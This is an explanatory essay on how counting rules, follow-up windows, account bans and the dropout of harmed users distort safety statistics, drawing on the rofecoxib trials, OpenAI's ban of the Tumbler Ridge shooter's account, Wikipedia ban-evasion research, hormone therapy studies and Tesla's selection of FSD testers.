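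One trial enrolled 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's and lasted a year. The other enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment, a milder loss of memory or thinking, and followed some of them for up to four years. The table lists deaths on rofecoxib first, then deaths on placebo.

| Source and counting rule | Alzheimer's trial | Cognitive-impairment trial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
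| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001, by intention to treat | 13 v. 3 | 21 v. 9 | 34 v. 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001, mixed rules | 14 v. 8 | 15 v. 9 | 29 v. 17 |
| Published articles, 2004 and 2005, on treatment | 9 v. 2 | 24 v. 15 | 33 v. 17 |
| Kronmal's analysis of all the data, by intention to treat | | | 57 v. 29 |

The later rows include deaths that hadn't happened by 2001, because the cognitive-impairment trial was still running. The first two rows are only three months apart. Merck's statistician found that rofecoxib patients were 2.99 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77), but in its report to the FDA, the US drug regulator, Merck said that its review of the deaths did not identify a specific increased risk.

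The FDA still became concerned, and in December 2001 it asked whether the boards overseeing the research knew about the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trial and thought it ethical to continue the other trial. Merck replied that the trial had no data safety monitoring board and that the company had not given the figures to the hospitals' ethics boards. The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

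The articles on both trials described rofecoxib as generally well tolerated. The 2005 article mentioned 22 deaths after patients had stopped treatment, 17 in the rofecoxib group and five in the placebo group, but gave no statistical test. Nonfatal events after stopping were also more common in the rofecoxib group. BMJ's *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (2011) describes a later analysis that found 22 cardiovascular events after stopping in the rofecoxib group and six in the placebo group.

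Comparing only the people who stopped can mislead, because those who quit rofecoxib may have been sicker than those who quit the placebo. Kronmal avoids this problem by counting deaths among everyone, 57 in the rofecoxib group and 29 in the placebo group. The relative risk was 2.13 (1.36 to 3.33), and most of the excess deaths were from causes other than cancer, especially heart disease.

### Merck's reply

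In its answer to the FDA, Merck called the differences in deaths "small numeric differences" that were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It said the trial was still blinded, meaning the staff running it didn't know who was taking the drug, and that it would not break the blinding without a clear safety issue. Blinding is worth protecting, but an independent board can look at unblinded data without telling the staff. APPROVe had such a board, which recommended stopping the trial.

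Chance also poorly explains the death counts Merck had by April 2001. If rofecoxib had no effect on survival, 46 deaths would split at least as unevenly as 34 to 12 only about one time in 600.

Still, the choice of counting rule explains less of this case than Psaty and Kronmal's article might suggest. By November 2001 Merck had combined these two trials with a third that it had ended early. The combined on-treatment analysis also showed a significant increase in deaths, with a relative risk of 2.43, close to the 2.56 by intention to treat. Either result was reason to worry. The bigger failure was not sharing a proper analysis with the people who could have stopped the trial.

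Merck also defended its cut-off dates. In VIGOR, an earlier trial comparing rofecoxib with another painkiller, the published article left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. Merck said they had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Including them raised the relative risk of a heart attack from 4.25 to 5.0, according to CMAJ. The defense is partly reasonable, because setting the date in advance stops researchers from choosing one that makes the drug look safer. But it doesn't apply to the dementia trials, whose plans specified an intention-to-treat analysis of safety.

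The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co stands by Vioxx article after corrected analysis* reported that Merck said it stood behind the original APPROVe results after the correction. The main result held up under the corrected analysis.

### How intention-to-treat can hide a harm

Intention-to-treat analysis has a reputation for caution because, in studies of whether drugs work, people who stop taking a drug dilute its measured benefit, as the noncompliers did in the Physicians' Health Study. In a safety study, they can dilute a measured harm in the same way.

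If a drug raises a risk only while people take it, the formula for that study, qR + (1 − q), approximates the intention-to-treat result. R is now the relative risk during treatment, and q is the share of the follow-up period during which the drug group takes the drug. A drug that doubles the risk will appear to raise it by 50% if people take it for half the period, and by 25% if they take it for a quarter. If they take it for half the period, a trial would need three to four times as many patients to detect the harm reliably. A company could therefore hide a short-lived side effect by running a small trial, letting many people quit, and following them for years.

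*Short- and long-term impact of aspirin cessation in older adults*, an observational study, illustrates the effect. In the intention-to-treat analysis, people who stopped aspirin had 0.63 times the rate of major bleeding over four years of those who continued. When the researchers counted only people who stuck with their original choice, and weighted them to allow for those who didn't, the figure was 0.48. Equivalently, aspirin raised major bleeding by about 60% in the first analysis and more than doubled it in the second. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, so dilution may not explain the whole difference.

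Dilution may also have affected VICTOR, a trial of rofecoxib in people with bowel cancer that stopped when Merck withdrew the drug. Patient Care Online's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* reports 21 thrombotic events on rofecoxib and 14 on placebo up to two years after the trial closed. Of these 35 events, 14 came after the closure. The relative risk was 1.50, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.94, so this result alone could not establish whether rofecoxib was dangerous.

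In its report to the FDA, Merck counted deaths over a shorter period in one rofecoxib trial and a longer period in another, and both choices made the drug look safer. For the cognitive-impairment trial, it counted deaths only up to 14 days after treatment, which shrank the gap from 21 v. 9 to 15 v. 9. For the Alzheimer's trial, it added the three months after the trial ended, which shrank the gap from 13 v. 3 to 14 v. 8. The report didn't clearly explain these rules, but the documents don't prove that anyone chose them to make the drug look safer. Requiring intention-to-treat analysis alone would not have prevented the problem, because researchers can still decide how long to follow people.

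### Reporting both, and following people who stop

Psaty and Kronmal prefer intention-to-treat analysis with complete follow-up, but they accept that an on-treatment analysis may be better at detecting a harm that happens only while people take the drug. They want researchers to collect all the data and analyze it by intention to treat even if the plan calls for an on-treatment analysis. This seems right. A patient deciding whether to keep taking the drug needs to know the on-treatment risk, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it also needs to know what happens to people who start it and then stop.

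Reports should also give the number of events in each group and when they happened relative to the last dose. In APPROVe, the relative risk fell from 2.06 to 1.79 with longer follow-up, even though the number of excess events in the rofecoxib group rose by nine. Someone who saw only the relative risks might think the longer follow-up had made rofecoxib look safer.

The follow-up has to include the comparison group. In a trial of two gout drugs, febuxostat and allopurinol, the rate of major cardiovascular events was 3.11 per 100 person-years during treatment and 6.71 after people stopped. *Increased risk of cardiovascular events and death in the initial phase* found similar risks after stopping either drug. With data on only one drug, a researcher might have blamed it for lasting damage. The increase could have come from stopping treatment itself. It could also have come from people quitting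 because they were already getting sick, though it remained when the researchers tried to exclude such people.

Following people after they stop taking a drug is difficult but feasible. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* describes a trial that tested whether two other painkillers could prevent Alzheimer's. Researchers obtained follow-up on nonfatal events for 98.9% of participants. In the celecoxib group, the median time on the drug was 16 months, and the median time under observation was 23 months.

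AI developers usually do the equivalent of an on-treatment analysis, because their logs end when a person closes an account or is banned. Tesla counts crashes within five seconds of its driving software switching off, a much shorter window than Merck's 14 days. Counting events among everyone ever admitted would catch more of them, but it can also dilute a harm. If half of the people admitted never use the system, the rate per person admitted will be half the rate per actual user. A developer should report both analyses. To learn about later harms, it would have to ask people at sign-up for permission to contact them after they leave.

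## OpenAI's account bans and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A developer can ask people who quit its product what happened to them afterwards, but it can't easily ask people it has banned, some of whom come back under another name.

When a developer bans an account, it no longer counts as active and adds no more violations. If its owner broke the rules more often than average, the violation rate per active account falls, as it did in the invented program with monthly bans. But the owner may give up, move to a competitor or open a new account, and the banned account's record looks the same in each case.

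By the third month of that program, the developer had banned 75 of the 100 misusers. Suppose 25 of the 75 open new accounts and continue the same misuse.

| What the developer counts in the third month | Violations | Sessions | Per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original accounts | 1,240 | 992,500 | 1.25 |
| The original people, including their new accounts | 1,490 | 995,000 | 1.50 |

Intention-to-treat analysis doesn't fix this by itself. A patient who stops taking a drug is still the same patient, but a banned account kept in the analysis only adds zeros unless the developer can link it to the person's new account. Counting all active accounts, old and new, would give the right answer of 1.50 if the monitor caught returning users as often as before, but 1.37 if those users had learned to hide half their violations.

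### What OpenAI has said about the case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter.

The main source for OpenAI's actions is a February 26 letter from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it to police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold at the time.

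After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account and reported it to police. The company already had a system for finding banned people who open new accounts. The letter doesn't say when the second account was opened or how the shooter used it.

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat violators and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use for violent activity. It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police and refer users in distress to local help. It would also keep strengthening its criteria for referring accounts to police, which it had already made more flexible. Under the new criteria, a user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time before OpenAI can identify a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police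 if the account were discovered today.

The new criteria will also affect later statistics. If OpenAI refers more accounts to police in 2026 than in 2025, some of the increase will come from the change in criteria, even if users are no more violent than before.

### Allegations and open questions

OpenAI has confirmed that it considered going to the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, staff debated the question in June 2025, and company leaders decided that the case fell below the threshold for doing so. Accounts conflict on who recommended what.

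*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits that victims' families filed in April and 30 newer complaints from people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended calling the police. The newer complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role.

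The government of British Columbia also sued, alleging that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. No court had tested any of the allegations when Weichel (2026) reported on that suit in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI had asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

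More evidence may soon come out. In early December a US federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating separately and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

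Mark Follman, a Mother Jones editor who reviewed large parts of the shooter's chat history, reported that the shooter was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack. Whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account is important for measurement, but Follman told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that OpenAI had declined to answer that and other questions about the reporting.

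### What the usage data would have shown

After June 2025, OpenAI's data would have shown a violator as removed, but the person was still a user through a second account with no ban on its record. If no system flagged that account, its conversations would have counted as ordinary use and very slightly lowered the violation rate. If a system did flag it, OpenAI would have counted a new violator, since it hadn't connected the two accounts.

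This case shows that a person can keep using ChatGPT after the record of their banned account ends. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether people who lose their accounts are likely to be violent. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the public knows about this second account only because of the killings. Reporters and lawyers have no reason to investigate banned people who never hurt anyone.

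### Published counts of bans

An estimate of the size of the gap would have to start with how many people developers ban and what share of them return. Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned and the number of appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
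| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The last figure is almost eight times the one before it. Anthropic may have had more users, better detection or more accounts opened in bulk. It may also be counting more kinds of bans. In 2025 the text beside the figures mentioned only violations of Anthropic's usage policy, but by July 2026 it also mentioned violations of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries can use Claude.

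These are counts of accounts, so a person Anthropic bans five times is counted five times. The 11.4 million accounts may therefore have belonged to far fewer people, but Anthropic gives no figure for returning users.

The appeals are some evidence of wrongful bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 11% of the number of appeals, compared with 1,700, or about 3%, in the previous six months. The true number of mistakes could be much higher, because about 96% of the bans in 2026 drew no appeal. Some users who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, but others may have switched to another product.

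OpenAI publishes less about bans. The headline figures on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for user data and reports of child sexual exploitation, but don't include counts of bans, appeals or returning users. OpenAI also reports its moderation in the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company puts warnings in the same category as suspensions of service and counts two actions against one piece of content separately. Readers therefore can't tell from the suspension total how many people lost access.

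### What banned users do next

The best evidence on returning users comes from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studied 8,551 pairs of accounts in which moderators had banned the first and later caught the same person using the second.

The median gap between the ban and the new account was just under five days, though it varied enormously. The second accounts lasted a median of three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the first. In about 32% of pairs, however, the second account lasted longer. Those users swore slightly less than before the ban and picked usernames less like their old ones. This partly supports the worry that returning users are harder to detect, at least for the more successful ones.

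The study doesn't show what share of banned people return. Niverthi and colleagues compared the 8,551 evaders with 55,027 banned accounts that had no known successor. The evaders' 13% share of the combined total isn't a return rate, because the researchers had filtered the second group heavily and it may include people who returned unnoticed. They also left out people who came back and behaved well. A developer would need to count those people too, since a ban has worked if the person returns and follows the rules.

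The number of undetected returns could be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite official Reddit figures, according to which moderators identified only 10% of ban evaders. That figure is probably better evidence of how many evaders Reddit's moderators catch than of how many a company would, because the moderators can't see users' email or IP addresses and a company can.

Other studies have found that bans drive a large share of users off a platform, though a few users evade them. Some people banned from Twitter for toxic behavior moved to Gab, a smaller network, where they became more active but lost their audience. A person who moves from one chatbot to another has no audience to lose, so a ban by one AI company may do less than a social media ban to limit what that person does next.

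### Following people after a ban

To measure how often banned users return, a developer has to link their accounts. OpenAI already does some of this. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban may include closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to detect new ones. A developer could use those links to publish a repeat-ban rate, the share of banned people it later bans again.

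The repeat-ban rate is roughly the share of banned people who return and break the rules, multiplied by the chance that the developer catches and links them. A rate of 2% could mean that 2% return and the developer catches them all, or that 20% return and it catches one in ten. Better detection would also raise the rate, making evasion look more common even if it hadn't changed. To interpret the rate, readers would need a separate estimate of how many evaders the developer misses, perhaps from a closer check of a random sample of new accounts.

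Reports from outside the company can reveal cases that its own systems miss. OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. A developer could routinely compare names in public reports of serious violence with its list of banned users, but this check would miss anyone who signed up under a false name and almost all harm short of serious violence. It could also match the wrong person.

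Recognizing the few banned users who return would reduce everyone's privacy, because a developer would have to collect enough information about every new user to compare them with the people it has banned. Payment details and identity documents would make this easier. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would be less candid if the company had a copy of their passport. Wikipedia doesn't require personal details, partly because exposure could endanger some contributors. Canadian privacy regulators would probably take an interest as well. OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) describes their finding that OpenAI broke federal and provincial privacy laws when it first developed ChatGPT.

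Linking accounts also produces false matches, because two people in one household or school can share an IP address. Niverthi and colleagues tried to avoid relying on IP addresses by comparing how accounts behave. After three edits, their model could rank a returning evader above an ordinary new user about 85% of the time. It would still make many mistakes if evaders were rare. Suppose a service gets a million new accounts a month, 1,000 of them from banned people, and its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It will flag 800 evaders and 9,990 innocent people, so about 93% of its flags will be wrong.

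If the service bans everyone flagged, it will mostly remove ordinary users. If it refers them to police, the mistakes could be much more serious, since people also discuss violence for fiction, history and news. For measurement, though, the developer doesn't have to act on individual matches. A small team could check a sample, publish only the totals and delete the links after a set period. The developer could also limit this to people it banned for serious violations. These limits would make the tracking much less intrusive, though some people would still object to a company tracking them after closing their accounts.

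### The case for bans

None of this is a good argument against banning people. In the example at the start of this section, where a third of the banned misusers returned, the bans still prevented 500 violations in the third month, though the developer would be wrong to claim that they prevented 750.

Catching people repeatedly also seems to limit the damage on Wikipedia, where second accounts made a median of six edits, compared with 15 for the first. The true difference may be smaller, because the study leaves out second accounts that moderators never caught.

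Bans can also disrupt organized abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia into handing over money. OpenAI banned the accounts. The scammers may have opened new ones, but that takes time, and leaving the old ones open would have helped them continue.

It would be wrong for a developer to keep helping someone who may be planning violence just to get a more accurate violation rate, even though leaving a dangerous account open and watching it could provide more complete data.

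## Hormone therapy and the users who remained

People with bad early experiences can disappear from a study even if nobody bans them. A study of a drug's current users will include few of the people it harmed in the first months, because they have died, fallen ill or stopped taking it. This problem helped mislead doctors about hormone therapy after menopause. Studies of women already taking hormones suggested that the treatment protected the heart, but in randomized trials, women assigned to start it had more heart attacks than those who were not.

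### The nurses and the trial

The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976, when 121,700 female nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a health questionnaire. Researchers sent them another every two years. The nurses decided for themselves whether to take hormones. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (2000), followed 70,533 of them after menopause for up to 20 years and identified 1,258 heart attacks and deaths from coronary heart disease. After adjustment for smoking, weight and other risk factors, current hormone users had 0.61 times the risk of women who had never used hormones (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). For those taking estrogen with progestin, the figure was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85).

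The Women's Health Initiative tested the same combination in a randomized trial of mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. It assigned 8,506 women to a daily hormone tablet and 8,102 to a placebo. The investigators planned to follow them for 8.5 years but stopped the trial in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall risks, including breast cancer and strokes, exceeded the benefits.

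The first report, in 2002, put the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease at 1.29. A hazard is the rate of first events at a given moment among people who haven't yet had one, and a hazard ratio divides the treated group's hazard by the other group's. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) gave a final figure of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54), or about six extra cases a year for every 10,000 women, and also broke the result down by year.

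| Year of follow-up | Cases on hormones | Cases on placebo | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 23 | 1.81 | 1.09 to 3.01 |
| 2 | 38 | 28 | 1.34 | 0.82 to 2.18 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 1.27 | 0.64 to 2.50 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.74 to 2.12 |
| 5 | 29 | 19 | 1.45 | 0.81 to 2.59 |
| 6 and later | 28 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.14 |

The downward trend was statistically significant. A woman who saw only the last row might conclude that hormones start to protect the heart after five years.

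### Heart attacks in the wrong column

An earlier trial, in women who already had heart disease, had found a 52% increase in risk during the first year of hormone treatment. Grodstein and colleagues looked for a similar rise among the healthy nurses, but those who had used hormones for less than a year had 0.40 times the risk of those who had never used them (0.21 to 0.77). The researchers thought there was a negligible chance that their data were compatible with a rise like the one in the trial.

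But they also acknowledged that questionnaires sent every two years gave them a limited view of the first months. They classified each woman for a whole two-year period by what she had reported at its start. Suppose a nurse reports in June 1984 that she has never taken hormones, starts them in September and has a heart attack the following March. The researchers count her heart attack among women who never used hormones. In 1986 she reports the heart attack, and they exclude her from then on, so they never count it among hormone users.

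The "less than a year" group therefore consisted of women who had started hormones before a questionnaire and reached it without a heart attack. Only nine of them later had a coronary event. They appeared better protected than women who had taken hormones for ten years or more (0.74), even though the trial found the most harm soon after women started.

### Depletion of susceptibles

Depletion of susceptibles occurs when an observed rate falls over time because the people most prone to the event have already left the group being counted. It can happen in a randomized trial even if everyone keeps taking the pills, since a person who has had a first heart attack is no longer at risk of a first one.

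Suppose investigators randomize 20,000 people, half to a harmful drug and half to a placebo. Each group has 1,000 susceptible people and 9,000 others. A susceptible person's chance of a heart attack each year is 20% on the placebo and 50% on the drug. Everyone else's is 1% on either. These risks stay the same every year.

| Year | Susceptible people left, placebo | Susceptible people left, drug | Heart attacks, placebo | Heart attacks, drug | Ratio of yearly risks |
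|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 290 | 590 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 800 | 500 | 249 | 339 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 640 | 250 | 216 | 213 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 512 | 125 | 190 | 150 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 410 | 63 | 168 | 118 | 0.73 |

The ratio of yearly risks, a simple stand-in for the hazard ratio, falls from 2.03 to 0.73. By year four the drug group has lost most of its susceptible people, while the placebo group still has about half of its own. A researcher who enrolled the remaining people at the start of year four and followed them for two years would find a ratio of 0.78 and might recommend the drug. Yet over the full five years, 14.1% of the drug group have a heart attack, compared with 11.1% of the placebo group.

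Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, warned about this in a 2010 commentary, *The hazards of hazard ratios*. A hazard ratio for year four compares only people who reached that year without an event, so the two groups may no longer be alike. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* lists the consequences he described for a harmful treatment. The overall hazard ratio is too low, and the ratios for successive periods drift towards 1 and may eventually fall below it. The overall ratio also depends on the length of the trial. In the example, it would be 2.03 in a one-year trial and about 1.3 in a five-year trial.

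Some statisticians now doubt that a hazard ratio measures a causal effect, even in a randomized trial. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) review these criticisms in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* and suggest that other measures may be preferable. One option is the share of each original group that has had an event by a given date, such as the 14.1% and 11.1% above.

The size of the distortion depends on how quickly susceptible people leave the group. If every risk in the example were one-tenth as large, the ratio would fall only from 2.03 to 1.83 by year five. Heart attacks were rare in the Women's Health Initiative, where fewer than 2% of the hormone group had a coronary event in the first five years.

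Manson and colleagues warned that early events among susceptible women could have artificially lowered the later ratios. A rough calculation suggests that this explains little of the 0.70. In the first five years, the hormone group had about 45 more cases than it would have had at the placebo group's rate. From year six on, it had about 14 fewer. Depletion alone could produce that shortfall only if about a third of those 45 women would have had a heart attack soon after year five even without hormones. But fewer than 1% of the placebo women still in the trial had one in that time.

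A better explanation is that the placebo group's rate doubled, from 0.28% a year in year five to 0.56% afterwards, while the hormone group's barely changed. Some of that was probably chance. Depletion could more easily explain the drop from 1.81 to 1.34 after the first year, because the roughly 18 extra cases in that first year may have come from a small number of women who were already close to a heart attack.

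### Turning the nurses' data into a series of trials

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, went back to the nurses and asked what they would have found if they had analyzed the data like a trial. Grodstein and Manson were both among the co-authors. This approach is called target trial emulation, because the researchers first describe the randomized trial they would like to run, then copy its rules as closely as the data allow. It involves five steps:

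1. Choose a starting period and find the women who could have joined a trial then. Women who are already taking hormones can't join, since nobody can assign them to start.
2. Divide the eligible women into those who start estrogen plus progestin in that period and those who don't.
3. Start the clock for both groups at that point, so that a heart attack two months later counts against the right group.
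4. Keep each woman in her group whatever she does afterwards, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.
5. Repeat this for later periods and combine the results. A woman who didn't start hormones in one "trial" can join the next if she is still eligible.

The third step would move the nurse who had a heart attack in March from the "never" column to the group that started hormones. Repeating the trials makes good use of the data, because few women start hormones in any one period. But the women aren't assigned at random, so those who start may still differ from those who don't, and the researchers have to adjust for whatever differences they have measured.

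Hernán and colleagues also estimated the effect of staying on the treatment, using inverse probability weighting to adjust for women who stopped treatment or started it later. The table compares the results with the earlier figures for the same combination of hormones.

| Comparison | First two years | Whole follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, current users v. never users | | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85) |
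| Nurses, starters v. nonstarters | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |
| Nurses, starters v. nonstarters, adjusted for adherence | 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) |
| Women's Health Initiative, hormones v. placebo | about 1.5 | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |

The early figures now agree well. The trial's figure of "about 1.5" combines its first two years, with 80 cases on hormones and 51 on placebo. The nurses' confidence interval still includes 1, so their data alone would not have established the early harm, but they no longer contradict it.

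The nurses' hazard ratio for the whole follow-up rose from 0.64 to 0.96, about 60% of the way to the trial's 1.24 on a logarithmic scale. Hernán and colleagues concluded that the remaining gap could largely be explained by differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up between the nurses who started hormones and the women in the trial. A longer follow-up gives more weight to the later years, when the hazard ratio is lower.

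### What is still in dispute

It is harder to say which change in the analysis moved the figure from 0.64 to 0.96. The figure may have risen because keeping women in their original groups diluted a real benefit, since many stopped taking hormones after starting them. The adherence-adjusted figure of 0.98 is evidence against this, although its interval reaches down to 0.66, close to the original result.

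According to *Point*, a 2015 article on study design, the puzzle arose because most current users had already passed the period of elevated risk when follow-up began. This is probably only part of the answer. In the trial, the hazard ratio was still between 1.25 and 1.45 in years two to five, while nurses who had taken hormones for two to five years had a relative risk of 0.53. Having passed the first year can't explain a difference that large.

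The women who continue with a treatment may also be healthier in other ways, like the men in the Coronary Drug Project who took their placebo faithfully and lived longer. Grodstein and colleagues found that current users were leaner and smoked less, but adjusting for such differences raised the relative risk only from 0.54 to 0.61. They argued that nurses were a fairly uniform group, with similar knowledge and access to health care. Such uniformity makes large lifestyle differences less likely but doesn't rule out unmeasured differences.

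The 2008 article's co-authors disagreed among themselves. Hernán has since written that the bias from studying current users "played a key role" in the hormone debacle. By his account, they negotiated the wording for several years, one removed his name after the journal had accepted the article, and others published separate commentaries, some quite critical.

The other open question is whether hormones affect women differently when taken soon after menopause. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and many women start treatment younger than that.

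| Comparison | Within 10 years of menopause | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Women's Health Initiative | 0.89 | 1.22 (10 to 19 years), 1.71 (20 years or more) |
| Nurses, starters v. nonstarters | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) |
| Nurses, adjusted for adherence | 0.54 (0.19 to 1.51) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.84) |

The pattern is the same in every row, but the difference between the groups of women was statistically significant only in the last. The trial's figures for women near menopause come from just 65 cases, 31 on hormones and 34 on placebo.

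I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) describes a later analysis that compared continuous hormone use with no use. For women within 10 years of menopause, the hazard ratio was 1.29 in the first two years and 0.64 over eight years, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.99. The researchers also estimated that it would take about six years for the share of women still free of heart disease to be higher among those on hormones than among those off them. This comparison is better evidence of a benefit than a low hazard ratio in year six, because it also counts the early heart attacks. But the interval around the six-year estimate ran from two to 10 years, so women starting treatment could not rely on it.

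### The new-user design

In 2003 the epidemiologist Wayne Ray set out a general remedy in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*. In his new-user design, researchers find everyone in a defined population who starts a drug, record their health just before the first dose, and follow them from that dose on. They exclude people already taking the drug, normally by requiring a period without it, such as a year with no prescriptions.

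Starting at the first dose captures the early harm. Ray's other reason for starting there was that a drug can change the measurements researchers use for adjustment. In the Women's Health Initiative, hormones lowered LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, by about 13% compared with placebo. Grodstein and colleagues adjusted for high cholesterol using answers they updated every two years. If hormones had already lowered some users' cholesterol when they answered, the adjustment would have removed part of the drug's effect. Measuring cholesterol before the first dose avoids this.

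An AI developer could make the same mistake by adjusting for how much people use a system. If a bad experience makes someone use it half as often, comparing them with other light users would hide some of the harm.

Standard advice is now to use this design, but many researchers don't. *New‐user and prevalent‐user designs and the definition of study time origin* reviewed 89 drug studies from 2018 and 2019. Only 40% reported using new users in both comparison groups. Of those, barely half reported that eligibility, treatment and follow-up all began at the same time.

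Some of this reluctance is reasonable. New users are a small part of all users, so the design discards a lot of data, and it may take decades to observe the effects of long-term use. *Point* argues against requiring the new-user design. It notes that researchers on a separate observational part of the Women's Health Initiative kept the women who were already taking hormones but grouped them by how long they had taken them. Their results were consistent with the trial's. This approach works if enough people are still near the start of treatment, but it can't include those who were harmed and left before the study began.

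### Starting the clock at first access

A developer that surveys its active users has a sample much like the current users Grodstein and colleagues studied. Suppose 1,000 people get access to a system on the same day. In the first month, 60 have a harmful experience and quit, and five more do so in each of the next five months. In month six, the developer sees five harmed people among 920 active users, or about 0.5%. But a new user's risk was 6% in the first month and 8.5% over six months.

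To find those figures, the developer should measure each person's time from first access, include everyone who started in the denominator, and report the share harmed by the end of the first week, the first month and so on. Someone who returns after a ban should keep their original start date if the developer can link the accounts. Otherwise they look like a new user, and their violations raise the apparent risk in the first month.

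When a program admits people in stages, only the earliest users have been present long enough to provide results for month 12, and they may be trusted partners. The first-month results include everyone admitted so far. The risk could appear to fall with time since entry only because the month-12 figures come from more careful people. The developer can check this by reporting each wave of admissions separately. It should also give the number of people behind each figure, as Manson and colleagues did. Their chart shows that only 1,339 of the 8,506 women in the hormone group were still under observation and free of coronary disease at seven years, mostly because the others had joined too recently.

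## How Tesla selected and suspended its Full Self-Driving testers

Tesla also admitted testers in waves, starting with the most careful drivers. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. From October 2021 Tesla chose new testers by scoring how they drove, and it suspended testers who stopped paying attention. Drivers could also switch the software off whenever the road looked difficult. Each of these practices can lower FSD's crash rate without making the software safer.

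### Admission by Safety Score

The test began in October 2020 with a small group. A year later it had roughly 2,000 users, mostly Tesla employees and devoted owners, according to Carscoops (2021). Other owners had paid for the software but were still waiting for it.

To choose testers, Tesla introduced Safety Score. Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score will eventually predict crash probability, CEO Elon Musk says* lists the five things the car measured: forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced disengagements. A forced disengagement happens when Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, shuts off because the driver has ignored too many warnings. Tesla used these measurements to predict how often each driver would crash, then converted the prediction into a score out of 100.

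Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that about 1,000 owners with a perfect score of 100 would get the software on October 8. Tesla would then wait several days before releasing it to owners with scores of 99 and below, as SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021) reported. "Last minute concerns" delayed the release, according to InsideEVs (2021), and it began on October 11.

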